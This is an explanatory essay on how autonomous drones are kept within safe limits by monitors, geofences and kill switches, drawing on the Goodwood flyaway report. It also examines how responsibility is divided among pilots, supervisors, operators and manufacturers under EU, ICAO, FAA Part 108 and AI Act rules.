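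Some conditions are easy to check. The drone can measure its height and the brightness of the light, and the crew can confirm the camera model before take-off. Snow is harder to check, because recognising it in an image may take another trained model, which would need its own learning assurance. The company could instead disable the selector whenever the temperature is below 3 °C. The selector would then be unavailable on many clear winter days, but engineers could verify the temperature check thoroughly.

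The blog post also distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the more detailed design domain of the AI inside it. For example, a drone may fly safely in light rain even though a few drops on the lens make the selector unreliable. Someone has to translate "light rain" into a limit on how much of the image the drops may cover. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* reports that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to do this.

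The selector can select a bad site even in the right conditions. It might misclassify a pond as a lawn in perfect daylight at 50 metres, and the domain monitor would not intervene because the conditions were right. The company therefore also needs a check on the chosen site.

If snow begins during a flight, switching the selector off prevents a bad choice but also leaves the drone with no way to choose. The monitor has to act while the backup can still reach a checked site. The drone's remaining range shrinks as the battery drains, so the threshold for acting has to move during the flight. ASTM allows moving thresholds but warns that they may be imprecise and need a safety margin.

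### Geofences and stopping distance

A geofence is a virtual boundary on a map that software on the drone prevents it from crossing. If the drone reaches the boundary, the software may make it hover, return or land.

The software has to act well before the drone reaches the boundary. Suppose the parcel drone flies towards the boundary at 30 metres per second, the software needs 1.5 seconds to detect the problem and switch, and the drone can slow by five metres per second each second. The drone travels 45 metres before it starts braking and 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 metres while it brakes. If its position estimate may be wrong by five metres, the threshold must be at least 140 metres inside the boundary.

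If a tailwind raises the drone's ground speed to 40 metres per second, the distance grows to 225 metres. The bridge drone, inspecting at five metres per second, needs only 15 metres. A fixed threshold that covered the worst case would make much of a narrow delivery corridor unusable, so it makes sense to vary the threshold with speed.

A geofence can help an operator provide the containment that SORA requires, but a geofence that runs on the flight computer can't stop the drone if that computer fails. The operator then needs a way to end the flight that doesn't depend on the flight computer.

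### The kill switch at Goodwood

The drone that flew away at Goodwood in July 2019 had a separate kill switch, but it didn't work. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes the quadcopter's two radio systems. One carried the pilot's commands, and the other operated the kill switch on a different frequency and with its own battery.

About 65 seconds after take-off, the drone levelled off without a command. The pilot told a colleague beside him, who tried to trigger the switch from a laptop, without effect. The designers had programmed the flight controller to level the drone and hold the last throttle setting if it lost the pilot's signal. The drone climbed for more than four minutes, at first at about 2,000 feet per minute. It had no satellite positioning, so it could not have a geofence or an automatic return.

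The drone carried no flight recorder, and the AAIB couldn't establish exactly why the pilot lost control. It did find several weaknesses in the kill switch.

- **Shared parts:** The kill switch sat in the same box as the flight controller and worked by opening a relay in the controller's power supply. The team had taken the box from another drone after a hard landing the day before, and nobody had inspected the circuits since.
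- **Silent failure:** The radio link to the switch worked in one direction only. If it failed in flight, nobody would know until they needed it. The crew tested the switch before take-off but never tested its range around the display area.
- **An unsafe default:** The relay stayed closed without power, so a dead kill switch left the motors running.

The systems shared a box and a relay, so their failures were not independent. An engineer who saw two frequencies and two batteries might have missed this and wrongly multiplied the systems' failure rates. A one-way link also made it very difficult to meet F3269's requirement that designers detect and handle failures in the safeguard's own parts.

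The AAIB concluded that the opposite wiring would have been more acceptable, because a failed kill switch would then have cut the power and dropped the drone inside a display area that was supposed to be empty. Over a suburb, that wiring could drop a drone into a garden whenever a small battery failed. The best default therefore depends on what is below the drone. A parcel drone would need something gentler than cutting the motors, such as a parachute.

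The UK Civil Aviation Authority had relied on the switch to keep the drone away from spectators, but the supporting calculations included no time for anyone to react. At the permitted 11 metres per second and a height of 20 metres, the drone would fall for two seconds and land 22 metres further on. The crew therefore had 2.1 seconds to trigger the switch for the drone to land within the 45-metre safety buffer, and 4.8 seconds to stop it reaching the viewing platform 30 metres beyond.

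During the display, however, the drone reached 25 metres per second. At that speed, it would have overshot the buffer even if the crew had reacted instantly. If it had been flying straight at the platform, they would have had about one second.

The AAIB considered it safer to trigger the switch automatically as soon as the link failed. That would have removed the reaction time but wouldn't have helped if the switch was broken. The authority had approved the flights without inspecting the drone. The AAIB recommended detailed evaluation of any onboard system that an operator relies on to control a serious risk.

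### Delegated oversight in EASA's draft

At Goodwood, people were watching and tried to intervene. Under Proposed Issue 03, EASA's draft guidance on Level 3, a machine may do the watching instead. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, delegated oversight relies on an independent "operational oversight system" that emulates a watchful human. This account is second-hand, because EASA doesn't mention the idea in its announcement of the draft or in its September conference paper.

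Suppose the parcel company has a trained model fly its drones over farmland at night, with nobody on duty. Under delegated oversight, a separate system monitors each flight and lands the drone if it behaves dangerously. Under remote oversight, that system would alert a person, who would decide what to do. Delegated oversight seems best suited to Level 3B, though the post presents both kinds as options for Level 3 in general.

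A run-time monitor is an obvious way to build such a system, but a good human supervisor does more than enforce limits. Someone who saw fire engines parked beside the landing field might keep the drone away, even without a rule about them. An oversight system with fixed limits would be easier to verify but would miss the fire engines. One with a trained model might recognise them, but the developer would have to verify a second model, which could fail in the same situations as the first. The post doesn't explain whether EASA would accept a trained model in this role or how it would set the assurance level.

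An onboard oversight system would keep working when the radio link fails and a remote supervisor can no longer oversee the aircraft. But it would need its own sensors and power, or it could fail together with the system it monitors.

### Who sets the limits

Under F3269, a monitor enforces limits that the designer defines before the flight. Suppose the designer requires the parcel drone to climb whenever a person comes within ten metres, and a child runs into the garden as the drone descends beneath a power line. A pilot might decide that hovering at nine metres is safer than climbing into the line, but the drone will climb because the safeguard has moved authority over that decision from the pilot to the designer, who has never seen the garden.

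Supporters of run-time assurance can reply that engineers and authorities can verify the limits before the flight, which they can't do with a pilot's judgement. An authority can question the ten metres, ask for simulated descents near power lines and find the problem before any child is involved. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, recommends verifying the architecture around a learned component with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. The component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture should prevent this from affecting safety.

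Even if a drone is proven never to cross a limit, the limit may be in the wrong place. At Goodwood, the operator drew its display area from a 2015 aerial image, but the aerodrome had moved one edge of the runway 15 metres in 2017. A geofence with those coordinates could have passed every software test and still enforced an outdated boundary. The AAIB recommended guidance on defining operating areas with up-to-date maps, accurate trajectory analysis and realistic reaction times.

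The reply is therefore convincing for simple limits, such as a maximum height, but weaker for limits that involve a trade-off, such as how close the drone may come to people or how much battery it may use looking for a better landing site. An authority can use verification to learn what the drone will do in those cases, but someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

A company could return some of this authority to the supervisor by letting them change the limits during a flight. But nobody would have verified the new limits unless the designer restricted the supervisor to a range engineers had already tested. For example, the supervisor might be able to shrink a geofence but not enlarge it. Even then, the software would need a safe response for any drone already outside the smaller area.

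## Who holds responsibility when control is divided

If a supervisor shrinks a geofence during a flight and a drone then comes down on a greenhouse, the damage involves the supervisor who moved the boundary, the company that trained the supervisor, and the manufacturer that wrote the software that selected the landing site. EASA's levels divide authority between a system and a single "end user", but they don't specify which of these parties is the end user or who is responsible for a decision that nobody on duty made.

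Responsibility can mean a duty to do something, such as checking the battery before take-off, or liability, which means having to pay for harm or being punished for it. A person can have either kind without having authority over the flight. A supervisor may have a legal duty to avoid a helicopter but no control that lets them do so. A drone's owner may have to pay for a crash they could not have prevented. In Germany, for example, the keeper of an aircraft must compensate people it injures on the ground even if the keeper did nothing wrong.

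### Five parties and one helicopter

Suppose one of the parcel company's drones is carrying a prescription across the suburb when a medical helicopter descends towards a road accident ahead. The helicopter isn't broadcasting its position, but a ground sensor belonging to the local traffic service detects it. At least five parties can influence what the drone does next.

| Party | What it decides | When it decides |
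|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | How the drone reacts to traffic, and whose commands have priority | Months before the flight |
| UAS operator | The route, the procedures and how many drones each supervisor has | Before the flight |
| Traffic service provider | Whether to accept the planned route, and what warnings to send | Before and during the flight |
| Fleet supervisor | Which alert to open first, and whether to override the drone | Seconds after an alert |
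| Remote pilot | How to fly the drone, if the company keeps a pilot on call | After taking over from the supervisor |

The traffic service recommends turning east. The drone has already begun to descend, because the manufacturer made that its standard response. The operator's procedures forbid flying below 40 metres near a crowd, and one has gathered around the accident. The supervisor opens the alert eight seconds later and thinks the drone should turn back.

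The drone follows whichever command has priority, which the manufacturer decided when it designed the software. If the avoidance function has priority, the supervisor's commands have no effect until the drone is clear of the helicopter. If the supervisor has priority, a command based on an old picture could cancel a good manoeuvre. Either design is defensible, but supervisors need to know which one they have. It would be unfair to blame a supervisor because the drone rejected a command it was designed to reject.

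The helicopter pilot is also making decisions, probably without being able to contact any of the other five. AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* describes a US Government Accountability Office report whose list of unresolved problems includes the lack of a universal way for drones and crewed aircraft to communicate with each other.

### The pilot's and the operator's duties in EU law

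For flights in the specific category, the European Commission's drone regulation makes the remote pilot responsible for avoiding any risk of collision with crewed aircraft. The pilot must stop the flight if continuing could endanger people or property. Before take-off, the pilot must check that the drone is in a safe condition and that the surroundings match what the authority approved. The pilot must also be fit for duty and follow the operator's procedures.

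The operator must write those procedures, ensure that its staff are competent, and name a remote pilot for each flight. It must also use drones designed so that a likely failure won't kill anyone or take the drone outside its approved area. This is a heavy duty for a delivery company that has bought its landing software from a supplier and can't inspect the training data.

In U-space, the airspace where the EU requires digital traffic services for drones, a traffic service provider authorises flight plans and tells operators about nearby traffic. It doesn't steer the drone, and its warnings don't relieve the pilot of the duty to avoid a collision.

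These duties fit a pilot with one drone well, but are harder to apply to a fleet supervisor. The Basic Regulation defines a remote pilot as a person responsible for conducting the flight safely. If the drone flies automatically, that person monitors its course while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time". A supervisor at Level 3A, who can override selected decisions after an alert, may not meet this definition.

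Under the Commission's drone regulation, the operator doesn't have to name a remote pilot for an autonomous operation, but it must ensure that its procedures properly allocate the pilot's tasks through every phase of the flight. The operator could assign collision avoidance to the drone's software and the weather check to an employee, but it would still be responsible for having allocated the tasks sensibly.

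However, the 3A supervisor can sometimes intervene, so the fleet falls between a flight with a named pilot and a flight with a list of allocated tasks. A cautious company would name the supervisor as remote pilot and also list in writing the pilot's duties that the supervisor can't perform in time, and what performs them instead. An authority could then refuse the application if that list were too long.

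### ICAO's remote pilot-in-command

Under ICAO's more traditional model, the operator designates one remote pilot as the remote pilot-in-command, who is in charge of the safe conduct of the flight. As in a crewed aircraft, that pilot is responsible even while someone else handles the controls. On a long flight, command may pass from one ground station to another, so the crews need a clear moment when the new commander takes over.

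ICAO built this model around aircraft that a person can control throughout the flight. In a 2011 circular on unmanned aircraft, it expected only remotely piloted aircraft, not autonomous ones, to join the international aviation system in the foreseeable future. An older National Academies report gives the reasoning in an American setting. Even a fully preprogrammed flight needed a radio link, because the remote pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions and giving way, and so had to be able to take direct command.

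On that reasoning, a person who can't take command can't be fully responsible. A lost link is a partial exception, because a pilot can still be responsible for choosing a safe return route before take-off. But it is hard to see how a pilot could be responsible for a landing site that a trained model chose ten minutes after the link failed.

Aviation law can also divide responsibility between two people. At US airlines, dispatchers on the ground have "joint responsibility" with the pilot-in-command for scheduled flights, according to an FAA document in the Federal Register. The dispatcher follows many flights, while the pilot, aboard just one, can give it full attention. If a drone company removes the pilot and keeps the person on the ground, that person must still divide their attention among many flights while bearing a captain's responsibility under a rule like ICAO's.

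### The American Part 108 proposal

Under Part 107, the FAA's existing rules for small drones, responsibility also rests with one person. *Section 107.19* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) makes the remote pilot-in-command directly responsible for the operation and gives that person final authority over it. The pilot must also be able to direct the aircraft. Rupprecht Law explains that someone else may work the controls under certain conditions, but the remote pilot-in-command keeps final authority.

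The FAA (2025) proposed Part 108 on 7 August 2025. The rule would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight for uses such as package delivery, farming and surveying. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, these flights would stay at or below 400 feet, and some aircraft could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) with their load.

The FAA had not issued its final Part 108 rule by 3 December 2026, and its legal deadline was 7 December. The White House office that reviews regulations had been examining the text since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the final version would be very close to what is already public, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. But the FAA has had more than a million comments to consider, some of them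 about the division of responsibility.

The FAA's proposal would replace the remote pilot with two roles. The operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety and security of the company's flights, including staff training. Flight coordinators would directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, but both would need security vetting. In a passage of the proposal quoted by DroneXL (2025), the FAA reasons that the pilot's role is shrinking as drones become more autonomous, and that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention.

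Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the FAA's description of the operations supervisor as "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation of all unmanned aircraft". The FAA uses nearly the same words for the remote pilot-in-command under Part 107, but the supervisor's authority covers every aircraft the company flies. A Part 107 pilot can direct the flight they are responsible for, while an operations supervisor could have final authority over 300 deliveries in one afternoon without looking at any of them.

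It is less clear how many of those deliveries would have a flight coordinator. The FAA lists both roles under certified operators, meaning those with larger, heavier or faster fleets. The agricultural pilots' association NAAA reads the proposal as also requiring both roles for smaller operators with a permit. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, operators would designate coordinators "as needed". SkyTrade's guide says a flight needs a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. The guide is a weaker source than the FAA's own summary, but if it is right, the manufacturer would decide whether anybody directly oversees a flight.

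A coordinator, if there is one, may have limited control. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups objected to the emphasis on simple interfaces and high-level commands because it would effectively rule out flying by hand. In the helicopter example, a coordinator might be able to choose "hold" or "return" but not steer around the accident.

The proposal also requires records that would help an investigator determine who contributed to an accident and make it harder for the parties to blame one another. Operators would record each flight's path and the names of the staff assigned to it. Manufacturers would keep test data and a history of each aircraft's configuration, and traffic service providers would keep a history of their software revisions. Operators would also have to report lost communications and failures of an automated traffic service.

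### Who gives way to whom

The FAA's proposal would also change the helicopter pilot's duties. Drones would yield to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, but crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to yield to drones. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) lists exceptions to the latter requirement for the busier kinds of controlled airspace, the most densely populated areas, and aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.

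The exception for heliports doesn't cover a road accident. If the suburb also falls outside the other exceptions, the helicopter pilot would have to give way to a parcel drone that they may never see. In the EU, the drone's remote pilot would have to avoid the helicopter. After a near miss involving the same aircraft, software and danger, the person who has broken a rule may therefore be either the helicopter pilot or the remote pilot, depending on which rules apply.

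Jim McClay of AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, told the FAA that the proposal would spare drone operators the "shared responsibility" that all other aircraft operators accept. AOPA wants drones to detect and avoid every crewed aircraft, including those that don't broadcast. Some drone operators warned against such a broad requirement because of its complexity, according to AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking*, though Amazon said its delivery drones had already detected crewed aircraft and manoeuvred around them. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal for two weeks in early 2026, so it may be the part most likely to change.

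Under the proposal, operators would use FAA-approved automated data service providers to help keep aircraft apart, and an operator could be its own provider. A company that also builds its drones would then be the manufacturer, operator and traffic service at once. That would make it easier for an injured person to know whom to sue, but there would be no outside company that might notice a mistake, so the FAA's approval of the traffic service would matter more.

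### How the AI Act reaches drones

The AI Act affects drones mainly indirectly. Its Annex I lists laws on products whose safety components may count as high-risk AI. Section B of that annex includes the Basic Regulation, as far as it concerns the design and production of unmanned aircraft and their remote-control equipment. Most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly to products covered by Section B. Instead, Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components, including rules for drones. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 is part of that work.

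One of those requirements is Article 14, under which developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
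- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A parcel drone can't halt in the air the way software that ranks job applications can stop at any moment without hurting anyone. Its stop button has to start another manoeuvre, such as hovering until the battery runs low or landing at a checked site. A company that wants to meet Article 14 with a supervisor's stop button also needs a justification for the minutes when the link is down.

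Article 14 describes what the overseer must be able to do, but not who that person is or whether they are held responsible for a mistake. Article 26 of the Act requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 108 refers only to the section that contains Articles 8 to 15, so it doesn't oblige EASA and the Commission to write a similar duty into the drone rules, though they could.

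The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in regulated products were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The new date isn't a deadline for drone operators, because their obligations will come from aviation rules that EASA hasn't finished.

In Issue 02, EASA lists managing "shared operational authority" among the main challenges. It sees accountability as unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, and says Level 3 needs specific consideration. Unchanged accountability is plausible for a pilot who chooses between three landing sites, but more doubtful at Level 2B, where the end user would apparently keep the same accountability with only partial authority.

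EASA's September conference paper, published three months after Proposed Issue 03, still suggested that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation. EASA may well want each applicant to give an answer specific to its operation, because the right answer for a farm drone could be wrong for an air taxi. But if an applicant's answer doesn't match the aviation rules and national liability law, a court could assign responsibility differently after an accident.

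### Passengers with nobody at the controls

China has gone further than Europe or the United States in approving passenger flights without a pilot. In October 2023, its aviation authority certified the design of the EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft from the Guangzhou company EHang. Its two passengers have no flight controls. In March 2025, the authority issued operating certificates for the aircraft to an EHang subsidiary and to a joint venture in Hefei.

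EHang describes an aircraft that flies preset routes by itself while staff at a ground command centre monitor it and can intervene in an emergency. "Intervene" could mean steering the aircraft or pressing a single button that makes it land, and responsibility depends heavily on which. Someone who has only the button can fairly be held responsible for pressing it too late, but not for how the aircraft descends afterwards. One of the operators is a subsidiary of EHang, the manufacturer, which helps because a passenger on that subsidiary's flights would be dealing with one group of companies whichever of them made the mistake.

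Wisk, an air taxi company owned by Boeing, is seeking FAA certification for a four-passenger aircraft with no pilot on board. In *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2022), Boeing and Wisk describe a "multi-vehicle supervisor" on the ground who watches several aircraft, communicates with air traffic control and can order a change such as a diversion to another landing place. The supervisor doesn't fly by hand. The aircraft carries out the order itself and handles most routine decisions.

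Wisk's supervisor has a better-defined job than a person who "can intervene". If air traffic control orders a diversion, the supervisor is plainly responsible for choosing the wrong landing place, but not for the aircraft descending too steeply towards the right one. Responsibility is harder to assign when an aircraft starts to behave oddly without raising an alert. Wisk promises passengers human oversight of every flight, so after a fatal crash a victim's family could reasonably ask why the supervisor noticed nothing. The supervisor might answer that they were helping another aircraft at the time, as the company had planned.

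In both cases, the authority can assess the aircraft and the company in detail before anybody boards. The parcel company in the specific category may fly on the basis of a manufacturer's statement, so if something fails, there is less evidence of who should have prevented it.

### Keeping a named person responsible for each flight

One answer is to keep aviation's traditional rule that a qualified person must be responsible for each flight. DroneUp, a drone delivery company, "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot from Part 108. It considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title that falls short of established roles such as chief pilot. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of US transport unions, objects that the proposal sets lower standards for key staff and pilots than traditional commercial aviation does.

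The best argument for this position is that a licence gives a person both a reason and the standing to refuse an unsafe flight. If a manager wants to launch into an approaching storm, a certified pilot can cite a personal legal duty and the risk of losing their certificate. A coordinator whose only qualification is the company's own course has weaker grounds for refusing. Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, noted that airline dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of training, while the FAA proposed no comparable test for flight coordinators (DroneXL, 2025). It wants coordinators to hold the existing remote pilot certificate with an extra rating for autonomous flights beyond visual line of sight.

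The main objection is that the named person may be blamed for something they couldn't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that people near an automated system tend to get blamed when it fails, which protects its makers and its reputation.

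In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators criticised both the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, and Uber's poor safety culture. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, so she was much better able to act than a supervisor with 20 drones.

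The objection is strong against giving a named person an impossible job, but weaker against requiring a qualified person whose duties match their controls. That person could be responsible for refusing an unsafe launch and for responding to alerts within a tested time, while someone else would be responsible for any failure to send an alert.

### Making the operator responsible

The FAA's proposal would move responsibility towards the operator. AVweb's account of the auditors' report describes this as a shift from certificated pilots to organisations and automated safeguards. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* calls it a change from "pilot-centric" to "corporate-centric", in which each company defines its own training. The drone industry group AUVSI supports the two new roles, arguing in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that they create "clear lines of accountability" for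 certificated operations.

There is a good argument for holding the operating company responsible, because it chooses how many drones each supervisor has, which routes the drones fly and whether to launch when storms are likely. If the supervisor in the earlier storm example loses 16 drones, the company caused the problem by assigning 20 drones to one person with no plan for bad weather. The company is also much more likely than its employee to have the money or insurance to compensate someone. Under the proposal, certified operators would also have to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and correcting hazards.

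An operator saves money by cutting back on the staff and training that would prevent accidents. Pilot Institute warned that companies could create minimal courses for flight coordinators. A large company might also treat a fine as a business expense, while losing a licence would end a pilot's career. An authority can reduce this problem by inspecting the training and having the power to ground the fleet. That requires inspectors who understand the software and takes much more work than testing pilots individually.

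The operator also can't correct a fault it doesn't know about. If a software update makes the landing model worse at recognising ponds, the parcel company may not find out until a drone lands in water.

### Making the manufacturer responsible

Manufacturers already have duties in both systems. They supply the statements or certificates that European operators rely on. Under the FAA's proposal, they would test their aircraft against industry standards and set the limits within which customers may fly. Making them mainly responsible for what the drone does would go considerably further.

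The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does something similar for cars. Each self-driving car needs an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself. If nobody in the car is ready to take over, a separate licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems. This model could be applied fairly easily to a 3A drone fleet, with the manufacturer responsible for how the drone avoids the helicopter and the delivery company responsible for having someone available to respond to the alert.

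The best argument for holding the manufacturer responsible is that it can fix a mistake in every aircraft at once. Retraining one supervisor won't help the other fleets that use the same landing model. The manufacturer also has the training data and test results, which an injured person would struggle to obtain or understand. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly addresses this by treating software as a product and letting a court presume a defect that technical complexity makes excessively difficult to prove. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

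A bad outcome doesn't prove that the product had a defect. A landing model that chooses a safe site 9,999 times out of 10,000 may be better than any pilot, and a court would have to decide whether the one failure was a defect or a risk that a reasonable person would accept. The manufacturer would argue, sometimes correctly, that the operator had flown outside the stated conditions. It could write those conditions so narrowly that almost every accident happened outside them.

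Heavy liability may also drive manufacturers out of the market. US production of small aircraft fell from almost 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1993, and manufacturers blamed much of the decline on lawsuits. In 1994, Congress barred most claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old. The episode suggests that a legislature may limit liability if manufacturers stop selling. It doesn't show how much liability a drone manufacturer could bear, because recession and a large stock of used aircraft probably also contributed to the decline.

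Nobody prominent in these debates proposes to hold the AI responsible. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA warns against describing AI as if it were a person. It treats AI as a tool, so responsibility stays with the people and organisations that design and use it. This is sensible, since a model that lands aircraft cannot pay damages or lose a licence. But it leaves the FAA with the same problem as EASA, because the designers and users are separate companies with an interest in blaming each other.

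An authority could settle much of this before the flight by asking the parcel company to complete a table covering situations such as the helicopter, a lost link and a storm. For each decision, the company would state who or what makes it, who could still change it, how many seconds they have, and which company pays if it goes wrong. The manufacturer and the traffic service provider would sign the same table. If the table listed the supervisor beside a decision they had three seconds to change, the authority could send the application back.
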